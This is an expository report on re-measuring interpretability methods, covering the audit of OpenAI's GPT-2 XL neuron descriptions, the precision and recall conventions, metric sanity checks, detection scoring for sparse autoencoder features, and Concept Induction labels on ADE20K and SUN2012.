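# Replicating interpretability results: what changes when an explanation method is measured again

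## Explanation methods and what it means to re-measure them

A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training rather than from rules written by an engineer. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns a statement about how it works. Researchers publish each method with scores for how well it performs, usually measured on a few datasets and one or two networks. Other researchers sometimes re-measure the method, or the explanations it produced, under different conditions. The scores may stay about the same or drop, and occasionally they improve.

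### What the methods produce

The simplest output of an explanation method is a label for a neuron. A neuron is a single hidden unit of a network that outputs one number, its activation, for each input or each token (a word or piece of a word). The label describes the inputs on which the neuron's activation is high. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use the example "years between 2000 and 2003" in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A feature attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to the network's output. For a photograph that a network classifies as an ambulance, the attribution map might show the flashing lights as bright and the road as dark.

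A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about watermelons. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a well-known one, the induction circuit, which detects that the current token has occurred earlier in the text and predicts whatever followed it then. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, for example, the circuit predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

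A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A steering vector is a direction an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. For example, adding a direction for cheerfulness should make the model's text more cheerful.

These outputs support different kinds of claims. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. A circuit is a claim about causes, so testing it requires intervening on the network and measuring the effect. Huang and colleagues test neuron labels by both observation and intervention, because a neuron can fire on every mention of a year and still play no part when the model predicts which year comes next.

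### Reproduction, replication and other re-measurement

Reproduction means running the original code on the original data to check whether it gives the same number. Replication means applying the same procedure to new data or a new model. Re-measurement covers both, as well as tests with a new metric, setting or baseline. A baseline is a simple or random alternative that a method must beat for its score to be meaningful.

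The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes between the first two in nearly the same way. Older computing papers may use the words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its two definitions in 2020 to match usage outside computing, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) traces both usages through the literature, along with a third tradition that makes no distinction. Because usage varies, it is safer to check what changed between two measurements than to rely on the term a paper uses.

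| What changes | What stays fixed | What a different result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reproduction) | Code, data, model, metric, settings | An error, an undocumented step, or chance variation between runs |
| Code, rewritten from the paper | Data, model, metric, settings | The paper leaves out a step, or one of the two programs has a bug |
| Data | Procedure, model, metric | The finding depends on the kind of input, or one dataset is easier |
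| Model | Procedure, metric, usually data | The finding holds for some networks only, or the method needs retuning |
| Metric | The explanation, data, model | The old number was right but answered a narrower question |
| Baseline | Everything, including the score | The score stands, but the explanation deserves less of the credit |
| Analyst's settings | Data, model, metric | The result rests on a choice that could have gone otherwise |

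In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) both reproduced and replicated a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues, who had studied what happens inside a language model when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt states that the iPhone was developed by Google, then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues traced the outcome largely to a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Dotsinski and colleagues repaired the original code and obtained the main findings again on the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

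They also found that the data did not match its description. The original paper stated that each model completed its prompts correctly when the false statement was absent, but GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Neither the original nor the new results supported one detail about where Pythia holds factual information. In the replication, specialised heads contributed far less on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and more recent model, and the models' preference for the false answer weakened markedly when the team recast the second sentence as a question. The original experiment was therefore reported accurately enough to reproduce, but its findings applied less broadly than the results from the two original models suggested.

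When a replication changes several things at once, it is hard to tell why the result differs, even if it improves. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, re-tested a method that extracts rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the image contains a vehicle". The original code was not public and one of the two original benchmarks belonged to Boeing, so they wrote their own program and ran it on handwritten digits and lymphoma slides, with different networks. Among new images that satisfied a rule, more than 99% showed the feature, compared with averages of 77% on runway images and 74% on road scenes in the original paper.

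The higher figure in the new study may come from its data rather than from the method working better than first reported. The new data were large and balanced, with thousands of training images for each feature, whereas one rule for the runway images was based on only five and scored zero. Without that rule, the runway average rises from 77% to 84%. Comparisons within the new study are easier to interpret because only the network varies. Across three digit networks, the 99% figure barely changed, but the rules identified between 60% and 82% of the images that had the feature.

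Replicating a result on a new model also requires deciding what counts as the same finding. Trott points out that the numbering of attention heads is arbitrary, so the seventh head in a layer of one network has no natural counterpart in another. Two circuits may match in function, position, when they appear during training, how they connect to other parts, or the geometry of their weights. Trott compared heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. The heads emerged at about the same time, around a thousand steps into training, but their positions varied considerably more, so a claim about timing would have replicated there even though a claim about the exact layer might not have.

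A new baseline can change how a score should be interpreted, even though the score itself stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a small demonstration using BERT, a language model, with randomly set weights, so that it had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to separate favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probe still reached a non-trivial accuracy. A probe's accuracy on a trained BERT is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on the random one.

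The same paper separates four possible causes of an unstable result. Estimation error is scatter across random seeds, datasets and settings, which ordinary statistics can handle. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so two careful analysts can report different circuits without either making a mistake; the paper describes this as the deepest of the problems. Finally, the quantity measured may differ from the one the claim is about, as when success at reading a concept from activations is taken as proof that the network computes it.

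A failed replication does not necessarily refute the original result. The National Academies note that some failures are useful because they reveal an unknown source of variation, and that whether a result replicated is often a matter of degree. A number can also change without changing the conclusion. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) distinguishes getting the same outcome from reaching the same interpretation. Desai and colleagues rank the checks, generally placing tests under deliberately altered conditions above plain reproduction. That ranking seems right for a claim about language models in general, but a null result on Llama doesn't refute a claim about GPT-2 small.

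### The case for measuring again

The argument for replication starts from the lack of a true explanation to compare against, except in toy networks where researchers have built in a known mechanism. Researchers can score an image classifier against known labels, but they can score an explanation such as "this neuron detects years" only by proxy, and a proxy score can be high even when the explanation is wrong.

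Huang and colleagues give the arithmetic for one widely used score, which compared a label's predictions with a neuron's real activations on ten text excerpts: five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five drawn at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" and the neuron fires only on "2000". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the error can show up only if a random excerpt happens to mention 2001. If a share $p$ of the corpus does, the chance of that is

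$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

With one excerpt in a thousand mentioning 2001, the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time.

The next premise is that the people who propose a method also choose the proxy, the data and the settings. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought 19 earlier evaluation methods into one mathematical framework, compared 18 metrics, and observed that papers often don't justify their choice of metric. A team that tries several scoring rules and keeps the one on which its method does best will tend to report too high a number, even if it acts in good faith, and readers never see the other scores. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) list selective reporting and conclusions that go beyond the evidence among the reasons machine-learning results fail to reproduce. They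 add that publishing a new positive finding takes much less evidence than publishing its refutation.

Other people then rely on the claim. Huang and colleagues name safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as possible uses of neuron labels. Tian and colleagues consider an SAE feature whose strongest examples are all harmful requests. An auditor who used it as an alarm could miss other harmful requests, because the examples show only where the feature fires. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 and had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's own examples. For only 82 of the features (6%), at most half of the new texts activated the feature, but the high scores could not be used to tell which features these would be.

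The score is a proxy chosen by an interested party, and other people are harmed if it misleads. Those people have good reason to want a second measurement, made with choices that the original researchers did not make. This holds even if published claims are not inflated, though there is evidence that some are. The second measurement is also a proxy that depends on its designers' choices, so it is no more the true measurement than the first. Agreement between two tests designed by different people is stronger evidence than either result alone, and disagreement is a reason to find out what each test measures.

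Even if an explanation need only be useful, as some researchers would argue, its usefulness is an empirical claim. For them, if a steering vector makes a model more polite, it hardly matters whether the vector captures the real mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this pragmatic view, treating explanations as models that help people predict and control a network, but still calls for error estimates and comparisons with random networks. Researchers also establish usefulness on particular inputs. Ortu and colleagues could shift GPT-2 small's answers from the copied falsehood to the remembered fact by adjusting two attention heads. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original prompts into subject areas, found that vehicles and computers made up over half, and reported that the adjustment was ineffective in areas with few prompts.

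The objection holds for a narrower set of uses. An engineer who treats a neuron's label as a hunch and tests it directly on the network loses only some time if the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues accept that use but warn against basing decisions on the label.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

A neuron label is a prediction that the neuron will fire on inputs that fit the description and not on others. The neuron fires when its activation passes a threshold the analyst sets. Huang and colleagues use zero, while other researchers count only the highest activations, such as the top 5%. Each test input then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it fits the description and whether the neuron fires.

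| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Input fits the description | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Input does not fit | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low.

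$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show why one number is not enough. A neuron fires on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
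| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision alone cannot tell "pet" from the overly narrow "dog", and recall alone cannot tell it from the overly broad "animal".

The same formulas apply to a probe or any other detector. There the alarm is the prediction and the property itself is the truth, so precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the property is in the data. Take a detector that catches 90% of positive cases and gives a false alarm on 10% of negative ones. Among 1,000 inputs of which half are positive, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 0.90. If only 1% are positive, it catches 9 of the 10 and raises 99 false alarms on the other 990, and precision falls to 9/108, or about 0.08. In general, with a catch rate $t$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a base rate $b$,

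$$\text{precision}=\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

The detector is equally good in both cases. A score from a test set that is half positives is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be correct where positives are rare.

Papers on neuron labels use "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways, and a reader who misses this will compare the wrong columns. Huang and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the firing, as in the table of four cells above. Others treat the firing as a prediction of the concept, which swaps false positives with false negatives and therefore precision with recall. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied a neuron labelled "central reservation" that fires on 95.5% of pictures of central reservations. They call this high recall, but in Huang's usage it is high precision. *A is for Absorption*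 (2024), which scores SAE features as detectors of a word's first letter, also treats the firing as the prediction, as do Formica and colleagues and *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026). From here on, this report uses Huang's definitions, whichever word the original paper used. The precision of a description is the share of fitting inputs that fire the neuron, and its recall is the share of firing inputs that fit the description.

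The convention also determines which of the two numbers depends on the base rate, the share of test inputs that fit the label. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the inputs that fit its label and on 10% of the others. The label's precision is 0.90 whatever the base rate, but its recall is 0.90 when half of the inputs fit and about 0.08 when one in a hundred does. Two teams can therefore correctly report very different recall for the same label on the same neuron because a larger share of one team's test inputs fit the label.

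## Precision and recall of written descriptions of neurons

A description of a neuron predicts which new text will make the neuron fire, so it is easier to check than most explanations. In 2023 OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the test text that made it fire fitted the description.

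### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the descriptions

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 a few of the excerpts with the highest activations, with each token's activation written beside it. GPT-4 then briefly described what the active tokens had in common.

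A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the description and some test excerpts without their activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$ across all the tokens:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

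Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in step with the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Half of the ten test excerpts contained the neuron's strongest activations and half were random. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives two reasons for this mixture. Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and no short description covers them all. Using the top excerpts shows how well the method would work if that problem were solved. Even with the top excerpts included, the average score in one layer was only 0.147.

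Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This took a lot of computation, and they mostly relied on the correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

OpenAI acknowledged the weaknesses of its results. Its shorter summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. More than 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Even these descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The method also did not explain how a neuron affects the rest of the network.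 For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might help count sentences. In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit one team member with first noticing that explanations were "overly broad", meaning that their precision was low.

### The audit of 300 descriptions

Huang and colleagues found about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and sampled 300 of them at random. They assembled two sets of sentences for each neuron. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and write a sentence around each. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the description. If a description concerned spelling, a small program judged the tokens instead, because GPT-3.5 has no direct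 access to the letters in a token. The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and discarded the rest and any ambiguous cases.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for a mean F1 of 0.56. When the team paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was 0.00. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's original score was −0.1, so descriptions with higher original scores did no better in the new test.

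The descriptions were far better than chance, but how much better depended on the baseline. Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a sentence fitted the description, using the activations of either random neurons or the neurons whose own descriptions were closest in meaning to the one being tested.

| F1 | One neuron, no probe | One neuron, probe | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
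|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Neurons with matching descriptions | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

With 16 neurons, the matching descriptions added only 0.04. Huang and colleagues conclude that the first few neurons included most of the relevant ones. The table also shows that a probe can extract much about a concept from neurons that nobody would have labelled with that concept.

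Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. Recall errors mostly involved text with no clear relation to the description, though that text often formed a coherent concept of its own. For at least 6 of 100 descriptions that the team inspected, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what was described. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but its activations were about as high when the researchers changed "minor" to "major" and "negligible" to "drastic". A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and the days it missed were ones without "on" in front of them.

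### Swapping activations to test for a causal role

In the second half of the audit, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons carried the concepts that GPT-4 had assigned to them. They had GPT-2 XL complete a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is" and stored the neuron's value. Then they ran "The year after 2023 is" with the stored value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carried the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answered 2024, the neuron did not carry the year in a way that mattered for this task.

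They applied the test to groups of neurons as well as single ones, using two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. The model could already do all the tasks, which included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by how strongly GPT-4's scores linked them to the concept, and by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens. They then swapped the top 1% of neurons, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

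Neurons chosen through GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better on number tasks, but still far worse than neurons ranked highest by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in the activation ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so a simple statistic could find the relevant neurons. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

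This second result doesn't contradict OpenAI, which had said that the method did not cover downstream effects. But for most of the concepts tested, anyone who used these descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random. Editing single neurons probably failed as much because of the neurons as because of the descriptions. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, editing just one will have little effect, even if its description is perfect.

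### Why a description can score well and still be wrong

A score of at least 0.8 and a precision of 0.64 can both be correct, because the two tests use different text. The neuron that fires only on "2000" is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random excerpts had about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 random excerpts for this one neuron. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing test sentences from the description instead of the corpus. About half of the sentences then mention 2001, and precision is 0.50.

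A second calculation shows that the original score can be high even when recall is low. Suppose the ten excerpts have 64 tokens each. The neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens that fit its description and an activation of 1 on five unrelated tokens. The simulator predicts 10 for the first five and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is then 0.995, although only half of the tokens that activate the neuron fit the description. Correlation is calculated from products and squares of activations, so an activation of 10 counts for about a hundred times as much as an activation of 1, whereas recall as Huang and colleagues measure it counts them equally. If the activation on the five unrelated tokens were also 10, the correlation would fall to 0.70, too low for the neuron to be included in the audit's sample.

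### Limits of the audit

The correlation of −0.1 is the easiest of the audit's numbers to misread. Every neuron in the sample had a score between 0.8 and 1, and restricting a variable to a narrow range weakens its correlation with anything else. Under the usual assumptions of a straight-line relationship with even scatter, a correlation of $r$ in the full population becomes

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

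in a sample where the scores have $u$ times their full spread. If $r$ were 0.6 among all the neurons and the sample had a fifth of the full spread, $r'$ would be only 0.15. Sampling error with 300 neurons adds about 0.11 in either direction. The audit is thus good evidence that a score of 0.95 promises no more than one of 0.82. It can't show whether a score of 0.8 promises more than one of 0.1, because nobody on the team tested low-scoring neurons. As for precision and recall themselves, the choice of sample favoured OpenAI, since these were its best descriptions.

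Another objection is that Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's claim for its high-scoring descriptions was about the strongest activations. A higher threshold would remove weak and perhaps meaningless activations, which might well improve recall. It could not improve precision, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of fitting phrases on which the neuron fires, so 0.64 is the highest precision possible at any threshold of zero or more. Weak activations also don't explain all of the recall errors, since the neuron for minor changes responded just as strongly to major ones.

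Recall also depends on the make-up of the test set. Huang and colleagues combined sentences written to fit the description with corpus text chosen because the neuron fired on it. The recall of 0.50 shows that the neurons often fire on text unrelated to the description, but it doesn't estimate how often they do so in ordinary text.

Finally, the results depend on how GPT-3.5 interpreted the descriptions and wrote the test sentences. For the neuron that fires on days of the week after "on", the measured precision depends on how often GPT-3.5 wrote "on Wednesday" rather than "Wednesday is". Many descriptions are also vague. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. A broad reading tends to lower precision and raise recall, and a narrow reading does the opposite. Huang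 and colleagues see this vagueness as a drawback of natural language itself and suggest that a programming language might work better.

The finding on precision is the most robust. Even in a test with a lenient threshold and OpenAI's highest-scoring neurons, about a third of the phrases that fit a neuron's description did not activate it.

### Which metrics can detect a wrong description

Two years after the audit, Oikarinen and colleagues examined the metrics used to evaluate descriptions. In their framework, an evaluation compares two lists of numbers over the same inputs. One list holds the neuron's activations, and the other records whether each input contains the concept in the description. Researchers choose the metric, the source of the concept labels, the unit of input (a token, a pixel or a whole image) and the dataset. Under this framework, methods that look very different are closely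 related. In one popular method, crowd workers look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the description fits them. This measures only recall.

Two sanity checks test a metric by starting with a description that suits its neuron and then corrupting the concept labels. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. A metric passes if its score drops by more than a thousandth of its range for over 90% of neurons in both tests. It must meet this standard both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match their concept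 exactly. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

Only five metrics passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens. Recall failed the test that added labels, because it never dropped. Precision failed the test that removed labels, and plain accuracy failed both.

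Most failures occur because the neuron rarely fires. For example, a neuron might fire on one input in 1,000 and have a description that initially matches it perfectly, so that every metric starts at 1. The first two columns of numbers below follow from the definitions, and the last gives results from a further experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Metric | After deleting half the labels | After doubling the labels | Identifying known neurons |
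|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Correlation, random inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Accuracy barely changes because at least 998 of every 1,000 inputs neither fire the neuron nor fit the description, and all of them count as correct. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on inputs that fire the neuron with the success rate on inputs that don't. After the doubling, half of the inputs that fit the description don't fire the neuron, but they make up only one in 999 of all inputs that don't fire it, so the average barely changes. F1 leaves out the inputs that neither fire the neuron nor fit the description, and it falls by a third.

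For the last column, the researchers used neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for guessing. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Precision scored close to F1, so this experiment alone would not have revealed precision's weakness.

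Bills and colleagues had also used correlation, but on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested that mixture, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation then failed the extra labels test because the score dropped for only about 60% of real units. On neurons with a known function it reached 0.66, slightly below recall alone. The problem was therefore the choice of excerpts rather than correlation. Giving so much weight to the strongest activations makes the score behave like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain the discrepancy that Huang and colleagues had found. Researchers can still oversample the top excerpts if they compensate by giving each one less weight.

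Cosine similarity passed the sanity checks, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first. F1 needs a threshold for firing, and no single threshold suits every neuron, which may be why it ranks below the metrics that use the full range of activations. The researchers also caution that hidden neurons could differ from final-layer ones, so the exact ranking matters less than passing the sanity checks, which is a minimum requirement. None of these metrics measures a neuron's effect on the model's output.

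Cost helps to explain why the weaker metrics became popular. To measure recall, raters need to look only at the inputs that activate the neuron most. Measuring precision requires labels for the rest of the inputs, most of which don't contain the concept. As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric passing both checks. *Beyond Top Activations*, a follow-up by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, presents two techniques intended to make crowd ratings affordable for inputs beyond the top ones.

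### Detection scoring

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed replacing the simulator with a simpler test, which treats a description as a classifier that separates text on which a unit fires from text on which it doesn't. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a few short passages and marks the ones on which the feature should fire. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees passages with particular tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting is right.

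For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation, and 100 that did not. Including weak activations exposes errors that a test on top excerpts would miss. One feature fired on "buffer" and on related words such as "buff" and "Buffy". A description based only on its top examples mentioned just buffers and had a detection accuracy of 0.74, while one based on the whole range also covered the other words and reached 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the description based on the whole range was vague and scored 0.54, close to chance, while the one based on top examples scored 0.89.

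Detection is also cheaper than simulation: with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features cost an estimated $588, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was only 0.44. Fuzzing, which like simulation depends on picking out the right tokens, correlated with simulation at 0.75.

A low detection score is a good reason to reject a description, but a high one is weak evidence that it is precise. EleutherAI reported its results as balanced accuracy, one of the metrics that failed the extra labels test. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features and their descriptions, calculates its fuzzing scores in the same way. In the earlier example of the label "2000 and 2001", suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001. Among 100 random passages on which the unit is silent, the chance that at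 least one mentions 2001 is about 9.5%, compared with 0.5% among five. If one does, a wrong answer on it lowers the score by only 0.005.

Paulo and colleagues recognise that random passages can't show whether a feature fires on a particular token everywhere or only in certain contexts. Most of the features they studied fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, so random passages seldom contain the token in question. One remedy they suggest is to take counterexamples from features that point in similar directions, since those fire on similar text. EleutherAI also tried a test closer to the precision half of the 2023 audit. A language model wrote ten new passages from each of 300 descriptions of SAE features in GPT-2, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the passages activated the feature. The cause could be the descriptions or the model that wrote the passages, and the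 same doubt applies to the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote for Huang and colleagues.

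## The same labelling procedure on a second image dataset

Huang and colleagues tested finished descriptions of a single network. A group at Kansas State University instead repeated a whole labelling procedure on new data and counted how often it succeeded. The procedure, Concept Induction, labels the neurons of image classifiers by searching a large hierarchy of concepts. It produced more confirmed labels on the second dataset than on the first, though the increase is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

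### How Concept Induction labels a neuron

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset that lists the objects in each image, but the network did not receive these lists. The team recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in the network's last hidden layer on 1,370 images.

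To label a neuron, they first split the images by how strongly they activate it. Images that reach at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation form the positive set $P$, and those that reach at most 20% form the negative set $N$. A search program then looks through about two million concepts, taken from Wikipedia's categories, for a description $E$ that fits the images in $P$ but not those in $N$. Whether a description fits depends on the objects listed for the image. Some descriptions join two concepts, so "mountain, bushes" fits only images that contain both. The program ranks descriptions by their coverage:

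$$\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P: E \text{ fits } p\}|+|\{n\in N: E \text{ does not fit } n\}|}{|P\cup N|}$$

Finally, the team searched Google Images for the top-ranked label and showed the resulting target images to the network. They used four fifths of the images to check the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. They confirmed a label if the neuron fired on at least 80% of the target images in the check. Dalal and colleagues call this percentage recall, while Huang and colleagues would call it the precision of the description.

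Coverage rules out very few labels, so most rejections come from the web check. Coverage is plain accuracy, which failed both of the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues ran. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.995. In the ADE20K study, 50 of the 64 neurons responded to at least one image, and all 50 labels had a coverage above 0.96, but 30 of them failed the web check. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but its neuron fired on none of the 87 web images.

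The published threshold for firing is wrong. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) set it at 80% of the neuron's maximum activation in an earlier version of the study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. For a neuron labelled "crosswalk", that is 8.72. They reported that 43 of 47 held-out crosswalk images passed, but the median activation on those images was only 4.13, so most of them fell below 8.72. In their later paper on error margins, Dalal and colleagues list the same percentages under the heading ">0". The study therefore counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero, the most lenient threshold available.

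### Comparing the two datasets

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applied the same steps to SUN2012, another annotated collection of scenes. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, compared with 19 for ADE20K, and concluded that the method transfers. Hitzler worked on both studies.

The 19 for ADE20K is a count of distinct labels, while the 32 for SUN2012 is a count of neurons. On ADE20K, 20 neurons passed, but two shared the label "skyscraper". Dalal and colleagues removed duplicates, arguing that repeated labels can mislead. This also affected their comparison with GPT-4, whose suggested labels passed for 27 neurons but included only 14 distinct ones. Removing duplicates from the SUN2012 results leaves 24 distinct labels for the 32 neurons. Six neurons share "snowy mountain", and "skyscraper", "cars"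 and "field" each appear twice.

| | ADE20K | SUN2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
| Network's accuracy on validation images | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 32 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 24 |
| Confirmed neurons with a significant difference on held-out images | 19 | 29 |
| Of these, neurons still firing on at least 80% of held-out target images | 19 | 25 |

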